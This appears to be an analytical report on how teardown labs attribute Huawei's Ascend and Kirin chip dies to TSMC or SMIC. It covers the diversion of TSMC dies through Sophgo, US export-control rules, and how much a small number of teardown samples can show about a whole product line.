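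N+2, the process that matters most for Huawei's accelerators before 2026, also differs from TSMC's process. Its gate pitch is 63 nm to TSMC's 57 nm, its cells are 252 nm high to TSMC's 240 nm, and it has three M1 wires for every two gates. A transmission electron microscope can easily resolve these differences, and an analyst has to account for all of them together. A TSMC chip might resemble N+2 on one measure, as TSMC's faster cells do on gate pitch, but it would differ on others.

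SMIC's N+3 process is easier to recognise because SMIC, working without EUV, had to find density in different places from TSMC. In 2022 Jones thought SMIC's most straightforward next step was to shrink its pitches to match TSMC's original 7nm process, which would have made the two much harder to tell apart. N+3 did reach TSMC's gate pitch and M2 pitch, but its M0 wires are tighter, its cells shorter and its M1 wires denser than TSMC's. N+3 also places the gate's contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which saves height and which N6 doesn't do.

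It seems very unlikely that SMIC also runs a secret line with TSMC's exact dimensions, though nobody can rule it out. SMIC would have had to solve the problems that made it relax those dimensions elsewhere, and then keep a second 7nm process running for customers who already had N+2.

### Error rates

TechInsights uses words such as "confirms" and "high confidence" in its public findings on Huawei's processors, but gives no error rate. There doesn't seem to be a published error rate for attributing a 7nm-class die to a foundry from its dimensions. Calculating one would require analysts to identify a large set of chips of known origin without being told the answers, and each sample costs money and takes several days' work.

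Academic research offers little help because it focuses on recovering circuits and mostly uses older chips. Karadağ and colleagues found that papers on reverse-engineering chips typically covered processes from 180 nm to 28 nm. Only four covered FinFETs, the type of transistor in every 7nm-class chip. The public therefore depends on a few commercial labs for analysis of Huawei's dies.

Some researchers have tried to establish origin without cutting chips open. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) cites work from 2016 on using machine learning to confirm which plant made a chip. Talukder and colleagues note that such methods rely on simulations or test data from the manufacturing plants, which are mostly not public. SMIC is unlikely to supply such data to anyone trying to trace Huawei's chips.

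Talukder and colleagues avoided this problem for memory chips by measuring their behaviour. They deliberately ran 25 memory modules from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix too fast, which caused errors whose pattern differed by maker and product. For each product, they trained a program on a single module and used it to classify the others, one page of memory at a time.

The program did best on a Micron product, accepting 99% of the pages from other modules of that product and at most 0.2% of the pages from any other product. It did worst on an SK Hynix product, accepting at least 69% of the pages from genuine modules but up to 29% of the pages from a module of another product. For the four products that could be tested, a suitable threshold for the share of accepted pages would still have sorted every module correctly. The other three could not be tested because they had either no second module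 or only the suspected fake for comparison. With so few modules, the true error rate could still be several per cent.

The method also grouped modules of the same product that came from different countries, so it identified the maker and the product but not the factory. It would also be hard to use on an accelerator, because a processor's behaviour depends heavily on its design, whereas memory chips are simple, uniform arrays that anyone can write to and read back.

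A die's dimensions can identify the process used to make it, but not the plant that ran the process. If SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Huali, as Ahmad and Wagner report, a die from Huali's plant in Shanghai could have the same pitches as one from SMIC's, and a teardown might credit it to the wrong company. Both dies would still be domestic. The limit matters more for foreign dies, because dimensions can't distinguish stockpiled dies from diverted ones.

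## Tracing how TSMC-made dies reached Huawei's accelerators

Outsiders eventually learned most of the route that Ascend 910B dies took to Huawei, because TSMC could look up who had ordered the chip. A die's dimensions don't show how it reached Huawei.

### Why most people expected an SMIC die

Huawei never held a launch for the 910B, so outsiders pieced its history together from server listings and customers' purchases. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, traced the chip to server products from as early as 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*. The Chinese company iFlytek unveiled a server containing the chip in August 2023, and the internet company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 of the chips that year. By then SMIC was making Huawei's phone processors and TSMC had been off limits to Huawei for three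 years, so SMIC was the obvious candidate for the 910B's manufacturer.

Kurnal's photographs of the compute dies from the original Ascend 910 and the 910B were published on the assumption that SMIC had made the newer one. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* described it as an SMIC die, probably made on N+1. The original die measured 14.6 × 31.25 mm, or 456 mm², and had 32 AI cores. The 910B's die measured 21.32 × 31.22 mm, or about 665 mm², and appeared to have only 25. The die area per core rose from about 14 mm² to 27 mm².

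Tom's Hardware offered two explanations for why the area per core had nearly doubled. Either SMIC's process packed transistors much less densely than TSMC's N7+, or Huawei had designed much bigger cores. It thought the first would be no surprise and the second was unlikely, without giving a reason. This reasoning was circular, because it explained the die's size by assuming SMIC had made it, and the size then seemed to fit SMIC. If the photographed die came from TSMC, like the one in the later teardown, bigger cores must explain most of the difference, because N7+ is only about 20% denser than TSMC's first 7nm process.

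### The teardown and the three explanations

On 22 October 2024, Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's top accelerators and found a 910B made by TSMC. Bloomberg's sources were people familiar with a teardown report that wasn't public. Bicheno (2024) asked TechInsights to confirm the finding for *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip*, but the company declined to comment, as it had to Bloomberg.

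In mid-October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, met TSMC executives and discussed whether third-party distributors might be giving China access to restricted technology. One of Bloomberg's sources said the TechInsights report didn't come up. On 18 October, after the news site The Information had reported a US investigation, TSMC promised prompt action if it found any sign of a problem, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Officials therefore seem to have suspected a leak through intermediaries before the teardown gave the public physical evidence of one.

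After the finding became public, heise online gave three possible explanations: old stock, continued supply by TSMC (directly or through another company), or a near-perfect copy by SMIC.

The copying theory was the weakest because SMIC's N+2 process has different dimensions, and TechInsights already had an N+2 chip, the Kirin 9000S, for comparison.

Old stock was a more serious possibility, because TSMC was making the original Ascend 910 in 2019 and Huawei bought large quantities of chips before the ban. But the 910B has a different and much larger die, so it could have come from old stock only if Huawei finished the redesign and TSMC manufactured the new die in volume before mid-September 2020. Bloomberg could not establish whether Huawei had designed or ordered the 910B before its blacklisting. If Huawei redesigned the chip because it had lost access to TSMC, as Tom's Hardware believed,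 there could be no lawful stock of the new die.

One difficulty with the theory that a third party ordered the dies for Huawei is that, as heise online pointed out, nobody could order a chip from TSMC without TSMC realising what it was making. A front company could not simply have reordered the Ascend 910, because TSMC had made that chip and would have recognised it. The new chip would have had to look like a different product. The 910B's die was 46% larger than the original's and had fewer cores, so an engineer comparing the two layouts could easily have missed the connection. But anyone who looked at a 665 mm² die full of identical cores should have seen that it was for AI.

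The evidence available that week slightly favoured the explanation that a third party was involved. Bicheno left open whether the chip was made before or after the ban.

### How the order led to Sophgo

TSMC holds the masks for every chip it makes and knows which customer ordered them, information no teardown lab could get. Once TSMC knew which die was inside the 910B, it could in principle match the die to a customer account with near certainty, because two design teams working separately would never produce the same layout for a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

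TSMC notified the US and Taiwanese governments in October 2024 that a chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company, according to its annual report, as described by the Taipei Times (2025). It stopped shipping to that customer at about the same time. Reuters later identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters, in a report republished by Claims Journal (2025), that TSMC's chip for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's 910B.

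These dies were ordered too recently to be old stock. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, wrote that Huawei used Sophgo to obtain them in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The 910Bs seen in 2022 predate those orders, so their dies must have come from somewhere else. SMIC could have made them, or TSMC could have made them for an earlier order that hasn't come to light.

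Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. No public document shows how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei's packaging lines, who paid for them or what Sophgo's managers knew. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company, and CSIS refers to Huawei shell companies in the plural. It seems unlikely that a chip designer would lose track of millions of large dies by accident, but that is an inference from the size of the order. The public evidence does show that TSMC made these dies for another company after the ban and that Huawei ended up using them, which is enough to call them diverted.

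TSMC defended itself in its annual report for 2024 by saying that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses the finished products, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). This is true after delivery, but TSMC had the design and knew where its customer was based before it made the dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that the design was for AI applications and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, particularly given the risk of diversion to Huawei.

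In 2025, Tom's Hardware published a different account of the order, in which TSMC made the original Ascend 910 die for the intermediaries and SMIC made the 910B and 910C, which had "nothing to do with TSMC". This can't be right for the samples that TechInsights opened, because TSMC has acknowledged that its die is in the 910C. The 910C's compute dies are about 665 mm² each, too large to be the original Ascend 910's 456 mm² die.

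### How many dies TSMC made

CSIS, Heim and SemiAnalysis have each estimated the size of the order. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B logic dies and that Huawei had all of them. Heim told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably reached Huawei. SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 2.9 million.

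These estimates are compatible, since 2.9 million is more than 2 million, but they may not be independent. CSIS attributed its figure to officials, who could have seen TSMC's records or repeated someone else's estimate. Nobody has published the order itself, and the Reuters report doesn't explain how Heim reached his number.

Reports of these figures also confuse dies with accelerators. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* refers to enough TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips. That would be true of the 910B, which uses one compute die, but a 910C uses two, so 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million 910Cs if every package worked. At the 75% packaging survival rate CSIS reported, Huawei would get about 1.1 million. CSIS's estimate of 2 million dies would give 750,000 at the same rate.

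It also isn't clear whether the estimates count only working dies. At the defect density TSMC achieved in 2020, about half of all dies this size would have a fatal defect. CSIS treated all 2 million dies as usable when it assumed they were enough for 1 million 910Cs. If the officials meant every die TSMC printed, Huawei might have received only about 1 million perfect ones, plus others it could sell with some cores disabled. TSMC's yield had probably improved by 2023, which would make the difference smaller.

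The reported size of the possible penalty gives a rough check on the die estimates. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, and Reuters' sources said TSMC could face $1 billion or more, so the transactions must have been worth at least $500 million. Spread over 2.9 million dies, that is about $170 per die, or around $7,100 per wafer at 41 working dies per wafer. With 2 million dies, it is about $10,250 per wafer. Both are minimum prices and believable for a 7nm wafer, so the check supports the general scale of the estimates but can't show which is closer.

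An order this size would have needed between 49,000 and 71,000 wafers at that yield. Over two years, that is at most 3,000 wafers a month, well under 1% of the world's capacity for 7nm and more advanced chips. A diverted order large enough to supply most of Huawei's accelerators for a year or more would therefore have been easy to miss by looking at volumes alone.

### The 910C teardowns of 2025

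TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had received an Ascend 910C, completed its first analyses and released them to subscribers. It didn't mention a foundry in the announcement. The result became public on 3 October, when Bloomberg reported TechInsights' conclusion that TSMC made the dies.

This finding was better supported than the one from 2024. Bloomberg's first report relied on anonymous sources and left unclear whether TechInsights had opened more than one accelerator. TechInsights itself issued a statement about the 910C, and Bloomberg Law reports that the firm found the foreign parts in multiple samples.

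In 2024 TSMC had said only that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. A year later it said that the 910C contained the same die that TechInsights had examined in October 2024, "and not … a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology". It added that it had stopped producing and selling the chip. TSMC had an interest in saying this, because it implies that none of its dies had leaked to Huawei since 2024. But TSMC was also in effect admitting that its own chip was in Huawei's newest accelerator, which a company under investigation would be unlikely to do if it weren't true.

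The memory in the 910C may have reached Huawei by a different route. TechInsights found an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the US planned to restrict HBM sales to China. The restrictions took effect that December, according to CSIS, so Huawei had about four months after the report to buy the memory lawfully. Notebookcheck reports that some Chinese buyers have been removing HBM from products packaged loosely for that purpose, which would get around the controls. The maker's mark on a memory die is the same in both cases, so it can't show which route the memory took.

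The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited the 910C teardown as evidence that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, not China. That fairly describes the dies in the samples TechInsights opened, but Huawei still had to get those dies packaged, and the teardowns don't show who made the dies in other 910Cs.

### Dating a die

To tell a stockpiled die from a diverted one, an analyst needs to know when the foundry made it. An accelerator can carry several dates, but most of them don't show when the die was made.

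The code printed on a package usually gives the year and week of assembly. The die inside must be older, possibly by years, because dies keep for a long time in dry storage. For example, a 910B with a package code from the middle of 2024 could contain a die from a 2020 stockpile, from Sophgo's orders in 2023, or from SMIC two months before assembly.

A package date before the cut-off is much more useful. The Kirin 9006C in Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop was packaged about two weeks before TSMC's last permitted shipments. TSMC had only begun volume production on its 5nm process in 2020, so it must have made the die no more than a few months before it was packaged. The chip was therefore lawful stock that Huawei kept for more than three years before selling it at the end of 2023.

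The laptop also shows that a product's release date is a poor guide to when its chips were made. Anyone who assumed that a 2023 laptop had a processor made in 2023 would have credited SMIC with a process it didn't have.

Analysts have to look at the die itself to find the earliest date it could have been made. Designers usually put a part number on the die and often a revision code, which changes when they alter the design and order new masks. A die can't be older than its revision, so if a 910B die had a revision that Huawei finished in 2022, it could not be stock from 2020. Outsiders rarely know when a designer finished a revision, so they often have to rely on when it first appeared in a product, which is always somewhat later.

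| Clue | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Package date code | The die is no newer than this | Kirin 9006C: week 35 of 2020 |
| Date code on a memory stack | The package is no older than this; the logic die could be | HBM in a 910C |
| Design revision | The die is no older than the revision | A new set of masks |
| Start of the process | The die is no older than the process | TSMC's 5nm process: 2020 |
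| Foundry's order records | The actual date of manufacture | Sophgo's orders: 2023 and 2024 |

TSMC's statement about the 910C combined two of these clues. TechInsights could test the part about the die's design, because an outsider can compare photographs of two dies to see whether their designs match. But TSMC could have made dies with the same revision at any time during 2023 and 2024. Only its own production records can show when it made each batch and whether it made any after October 2024.

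The public evidence on the 910B includes no date from the chip itself. Its dies count as diverted because of the order records. If TSMC had been unable to trace the order, or had chosen not to report it, people might still be arguing over whether Huawei was using old stock.

### What the law requires as evidence

The US foreign direct product rule extends American export rules to goods made abroad with American technology, including the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan. Since September 2020, it has barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence, so whether TSMC sold a die to Huawei lawfully depends on the date.

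The Sophgo order could also be unlawful because TSMC needs a US licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China, according to the Reuters report. If the 910B die was one of those chips, investigators would need only the design, the customer's location and the date of the order, all of which TSMC has on file, and wouldn't have to prove that Sophgo passed the die to Huawei.

#### Sophgo's listing

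In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) covers 16 entities, including Sophgo's affiliates in China and two companies in Singapore. To list an entity, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities against US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee drawn from several government departments decides by majority vote.

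Officials justified the listing partly by saying that the companies "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". They also cited help with advanced chips that contribute to China's weapons and surveillance technology, and sales to Chinese public security agencies. The notice doesn't state that Sophgo diverted anything, but South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) says that Sophgo's chip had been illegally incorporated into a Huawei processor. That may be right, though the matching design is stronger evidence of it than the listing.

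The listing effectively closed the route through Sophgo. It also covers foreign-made products that fall under the foreign direct product rule, and BIS presumes it will refuse any licence application. The listing does less to stop a new front company under a different name. The notice lists four aliases for Sophgo's main company alone.

#### The rule on foundry checks

A second measure in January 2025, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, addressed that problem by changing who has to produce evidence. Before the rule, a customer could misstate a chip's specifications or final user when placing an order. The rule requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any chip made on a 14nm, 16nm or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip unless it meets an exemption. Senate Banking Committee correspondence from July 2026 describes the requirement as making it much harder for companies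 like Huawei to divert chips from TSMC.

The presumption would probably have covered the 910B die. TSMC's N7 process can fit about 91 million transistors on a square millimetre, so a 665 mm² die could hold around 60 billion. A foundry can tell from the size that such a die isn't for a phone, whatever the customer says.

Enforcement of the foundry rule came into doubt within months, when the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate Biden-era regulation that the foundry rule referred to. In an August 2026 letter, Moolenaar argued that this left it unclear whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. According to Alper, he warned of another failure like Sophgo's if foundries decided the rule didn't apply to them. House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)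 describes the letter as asking BIS to make clear that the rule remained in effect. By Moolenaar's account, foundries had generally been complying anyway.

Other members of Congress had raised similar concerns. In April, the House Select Committee on China listed the use of shell companies to evade foundry checks among its findings. In June, Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked BIS to address subsidiaries of Chinese firms that order custom chips, the Miami Herald reported.

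BIS settled much of this in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and narrows the ways of overcoming the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A foundry needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless their designer is "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain groups of countries can qualify as authorized. Under this rule, Sophgo could not have obtained dies from TSMC by giving a false specification. A front company would have to be based in one of those places, or appear to be, and hide its ownership.

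Stricter checks also affect companies with no connection to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had put several shipments to Chinese and other designers on hold while it reviewed their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). Phone and car chips fall under the presumption because they use the same processes.

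#### The May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips

BIS also issued guidance in May 2025 about China's own advanced AI chips, naming the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The guidance relies on General Prohibition 10, which forbids buying, selling, using or servicing an item while knowing that someone broke the export rules in making or supplying it. It warns companies to presume that these chips involve such a violation. BIS first said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke US rules, then softened the announcement to a warning about the risks.

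The presumption doesn't depend on which foundry made the die. Diverting TSMC dies to Huawei broke the rules on supplying the company, and BIS considers it likely that Chinese-made dies depended on American tools, software or technology that needed a licence. A buyer therefore can't avoid the problem by showing that a 910C contains only SMIC dies. Proof that BIS had licensed the chip's production and supply would help. The guidance exempts people who obtain a chip only to analyse its technical capabilities, including by destructive testing, so teardown labs can continue their work.

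#### The possible penalty for TSMC

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the Sophgo order. The US government had taken no public action against the company at that time, and Reuters could not determine when or how the matter would end. Several outlets, including Notebookcheck in October 2025, have reported that the United States fined TSMC $1 billion, a claim that seems to come from the Reuters report.

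A later announcement suggests that BIS had not imposed the fine by early 2026. On 12 February, BIS (2026) announced that the equipment maker Applied Materials would pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China, and called the penalty its second-highest ever. The disk-drive maker Seagate had agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei, so a $1 billion fine on TSMC would have made the Applied Materials penalty the third-highest. The ranking must have left out the $1 billion that the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to pay in 2018, but BIS would have had little reason to leave out a recent fine on TSMC as well.

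Neither BIS nor TSMC appears to have announced a penalty between then and early December 2026. The House committee's letter of December 2025 praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" for nearly three million chips. That phrase could refer to the investigation or to the November 2024 order that made TSMC stop shipping AI chips of 7nm or better to China, so it does not confirm a fine. TSMC is, or was, under investigation, and any penalty still appears to be only a possibility.

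The $1 billion figure is also close to a maximum, because it assumes the full penalty of twice the value of the sales. Seagate's penalty was about 27% of the more than $1.1 billion of drives it had shipped. At that rate, TSMC would pay about $136 million on $500 million of dies. But Reuters noted that Trump administration officials had said they would seek higher penalties than in the past.

To bring a case, BIS normally sends the company a proposed charging letter that lists the dates of the alleged violations, the value of the goods and the formula for the penalty. The company has 30 days to respond. A teardown provides none of those details. It can prompt an investigation, as it seems to have done here, but the government would need TSMC's invoices and shipping records to calculate a fine.

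## What a few teardowns can show about a whole product line

TechInsights has found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910B and the 910C, but it opened only a few of the chips Huawei sold. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and said these totals included dies from both TSMC and SMIC. If so, two accelerators with the same name can contain dies from different foundries, and a teardown shows who made the dies in the chip that was opened but not in the rest of the product line.

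### Why one name can cover two foundries

Analysts usually treat one teardown as enough to identify a chip's manufacturer, and for most chips they are right. A company that moves a design to another foundry has to lay out the circuits again and pay for new masks, so most chips have a single manufacturer. When TechInsights found TSMC's process in the Kirin 9006C laptop processor, one sample was enough because no Chinese foundry had a 5nm process that could have made the same chip.

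Huawei had an unusual reason to pay for two versions of its Ascend compute die. Its supply of TSMC dies could stop at any moment, as it did in October 2024. An SMIC version could run the same software and fit the same package, so Huawei would not have needed to give it a new name.

A single sample can be misleading. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in one Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max and CXMT memory in another, so a lab that bought only one phone could have named either company as the supplier for the whole model.

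A single package can also contain dies from different foundries. TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) relays a report that Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor combines 5nm computing dies from TSMC with a large input/output die from SMIC, possibly made on a 14nm process. A lab that examined only the input/output die could have attributed the whole processor to SMIC, so teardown reports need to name the die that was examined.

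### How much a run of identical results rules out

Suppose a share p of all 910Cs contains dies from somewhere other than TSMC, and a lab picks n chips at random. The chance that all n contain TSMC dies is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a run of TSMC dies becomes unlikely, and the usual cut-off is the value of p at which its chance falls to 5%:

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random samples, all TSMC-made | 95% upper bound on the share from elsewhere |
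|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

One TSMC die therefore rules out very little. Even five in a row are compatible with SMIC having made nearly half the dies. The number of chips Huawei sold hardly affects the upper bound on SMIC's share, as long as it is much larger than the sample. It takes 59 samples to bring that bound down to 5%, whether the product line has 100,000 chips or a million.

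The 45% bound is the largest share from elsewhere that the sample doesn't rule out by the usual standard, not a best guess. If every share from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, finding five TSMC dies would lower the expected share from elsewhere to 14%, which is 1 ÷ (n + 2) with n = 5.

Bloomberg Law reported that Huawei had used foreign components in "at least some" of its leading Ascend chips, an appropriate phrase for this kind of evidence. The public report doesn't give the number of 910Cs TechInsights opened. If SMIC had made the dies in half of all 910Cs, two random samples would both contain TSMC dies 25% of the time, but five would all contain them only 3% of the time. With two samples, the finding is almost no evidence against the mixture that Patel and colleagues describe. With five or more, it would be fairly good evidence that SMIC's share was below half when TechInsights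 bought its chips.

### Why real samples are worse than random ones

The formula assumes that every chip was equally likely to reach the lab. TechInsights couldn't ensure that, because it had to buy what was for sale. Its 910B came on an Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card, and according to heise online, Huawei had published no official documentation for either the chip or the card. Chips on single cards may come from different production runs than chips in the large systems Huawei sells to cloud companies.

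Chips from one seller also tend to resemble each other. Foundries process wafers in lots, usually of 25. At the yield TSMC had reached by 2020, one lot would supply about 1,000 working dies of this size, enough for roughly 380 finished 910Cs after packaging losses. Every accelerator in one of Huawei's 384-chip systems could therefore contain dies from a single lot, and a lab would then learn little more from opening ten of them than from opening one.

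Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of samples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of chips from each source and ρ measures how alike those chips are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a lab opens five chips from each of two servers and ρ is 0.8, the ten chips count as about 2.4 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 26% to 72%. Nobody outside Huawei knows the value of ρ, but it is probably close to 1 for two logic dies in the same package, so counting both as separate samples would exaggerate the evidence.

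Tearing down more chips from the same period can't show whether later ones contain dies from a different foundry. TechInsights had its 910C by August 2025, when Huawei still had a stock of TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out within nine months of their September article. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could build another 430,000 910Cs in 2026, and those are the most likely to contain SMIC dies.

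If a lab had opened ten random 910Cs from 2025 and found TSMC dies in all of them, the upper bound on SMIC's share of that year's output would be 26%. Patel and colleagues put 2025 production at 653,000 units, so 2025 and 2026 together would come to about 1.08 million. If SMIC had supplied 26% of the chips in 2025 and all of them in 2026, its share of the total would be 55%, so the ten teardowns couldn't rule out an SMIC majority over the two years.

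Outsiders also don't know where most of the chips went. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* reports that Huawei described its Atlas 950 systems as being in large-scale commercial use but didn't elaborate. Huawei announced a maximum of 8,192 accelerators per system, but the one it showed in July 2026 had 1,024. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and a lab buying on the open market would probably never get one of them.

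Buying samples may also have become harder. China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, the month the firm's 910C finding became public, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*. Chinese sellers now have a reason to avoid the firm, and those still willing to deal with it may not be typical.

### One SMIC-made die would settle more than many TSMC-made ones

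One 910C with SMIC logic dies, bought through an ordinary seller, would prove that China can make dies for an accelerator that Huawei sells. However many teardowns found only TSMC dies, they would not prove that it can't, because the next chip might be different. The public evidence on the 910 series therefore supports a strong conclusion about the diversion of TSMC dies but only a weak one about SMIC, which may have made dies for chips that no lab has opened.

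Finding a single SMIC die would be weak evidence about volume. If one chip in a random sample of ten had SMIC dies, the 95% confidence interval for SMIC's share would run from about 0.3% to 45%, so SMIC could have made anything from a small trial batch to nearly half of production.

The argument also depends on identifying the die correctly. If a lab mistook a TSMC die for an SMIC one 1% of the time, it would have a 45% chance of making at least one such mistake among 59 TSMC dies, and it would then announce a domestic accelerator that didn't exist. A surprising result from a large sample therefore needs a second test more than a routine result does.

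### Who does the teardowns and what they publish

A second lab can't repeat a destructive test on the same die, so it would have to buy a different chip. If Huawei uses two foundries, the labs could report different results and both be right. The 910C has two logic dies, so a lab could avoid this problem by cutting one and passing the other to a competitor.

Few organisations can do a complete teardown analysis. Hobbyists and reviewers can open a package and photograph the die. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the reviewer Geekerwan did this with Huawei's newest phone chip. But measuring the transistors requires an electron microscope and people who can prepare the samples. Kurnal published early photographs of the 910B on the assumption that SMIC had made it, an example of what can go wrong when analysts have only an image of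 the die's surface.

The two main firms sell their results. TechInsights' public page for its 910C analysis, *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C*, offers help with pricing and availability but contains no findings. Ahmad and Wagner published many of their Kirin 9030 measurements for free but kept part of the process analysis behind a paywall. They say their lab can regularly release free teardowns of consumer chips while focusing on data-centre chips for its major clients. Accelerators are data-centre chips, so the findings most relevant to this report are the ones the lab is most likely to sell.

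Customers also influence how many chips a lab opens. TechInsights markets its process-flow report on the Kirin 9030 Pro for competitive benchmarking and for planning equipment purchases. Buyers with those aims want one die measured thoroughly and gain almost nothing if the lab opens 58 more. Only someone trying to establish where a whole product line was made would want the extra samples, and neither firm appears to have such a customer.

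Rivalry gives both firms a reason to seek attention. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) covered Ahmad and Wagner's new lab together with its most striking measurement. But rivalry also makes mistakes more damaging, so the two firms' agreement on the Kirin 9030, reached from separate samples, is stronger evidence than a second report from the same lab would be.

For accelerators, the independent support has come from TSMC instead of a second lab.

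| Chip | Foundry found | Laboratory | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | SMIC (N+3) | TechInsights, December 2025 | Ahmad and Wagner, June 2026 |
| Ascend 910B | TSMC | TechInsights, October 2024 | TSMC's chip for Sophgo matched it, according to Reuters' sources |
| Ascend 910C | TSMC | TechInsights, 2025 | TSMC identified it as the die from the 2024 teardown |
| Ascend 950 | No public finding | – | – |

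TechInsights told TSMC about the 910B before publishing, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024). TSMC could then compare the die with its own records, which is a better test than a second cross-section. A lab that found an SMIC die in an accelerator could hardly expect the same help from SMIC. Huawei and SMIC did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the Kirin 9030, according to Particle.news, even though that finding reflected well on them.

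### The Ascend 950 and Cambricon's accelerators

A first teardown would be most useful for the Ascend 950, which Huawei began making in volume in early 2026. There doesn't seem to be a public teardown that identifies which foundry made its dies, or one of an SMIC-made 910-series die, so there is still no public physical evidence that SMIC has ever made an Ascend die for sale.

Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the 950's compute dies on N+3. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), TechInsights judged that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because the limits of DUV lithography and the newness of the process would lead to low yields on large dies. It added that China might continue anyway out of national pride.

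These two positions conflict less than they seem to. TechInsights' March analysis was about commercial viability, and a company with few alternatives can sell a chip despite poor yields. In May, TechInsights wrote that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes, and the 950 takes that approach. The May analysis doesn't show who makes the 950, but it makes the March analysis a weaker reason to doubt Epoch AI.

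The case for SMIC rests mostly on elimination, and it is stronger than it was for the 910B. Huawei can't use its old TSMC dies in the 950 because the new chip has a different architecture and die size. TSMC dies in a 950 would have to come from a new order, placed through another front company that got past the checks introduced after the Sophgo affair. That is possible if Patel and colleagues are right that shell companies ordered the Kunpeng 930 for Huawei, but a large AI die is harder to disguise than a server processor. SMIC seems by far the most likely manufacturer, though the process could be N+2 if N+3 wasn't ready in time, and some dies could come from another Chinese plant using SMIC's technology.

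Any result from the first public teardown would be informative. An N+3 die would support Epoch AI's view and be the first public physical proof of a domestic Ascend die. An N+2 die would also be domestic, but it would suggest that Huawei had doubts about using N+3 for large chips, as TechInsights did. A TSMC die would be evidence of a second diversion, since it could not have come from old stock.

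Huawei's 950PR and 950DT chips use the same compute die, according to Epoch AI. A teardown of a 950PR would therefore show the die design used in both, but not necessarily which foundry made the 950DT's die. Huawei started making the 950PR in volume months before the 950DT, so it could have added another plant in between.

Performance tests can't replace a teardown. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, measured the 950PR's computing and memory speed, but both depend on Huawei's design as much as on the foundry's process. Analysts can run such tests on a machine they don't own, though its owner would be unlikely to let them cut up the chip. Ahmad and Wagner have said that future teardowns will cover Ascend chips, so teardown evidence for these chips may become available.

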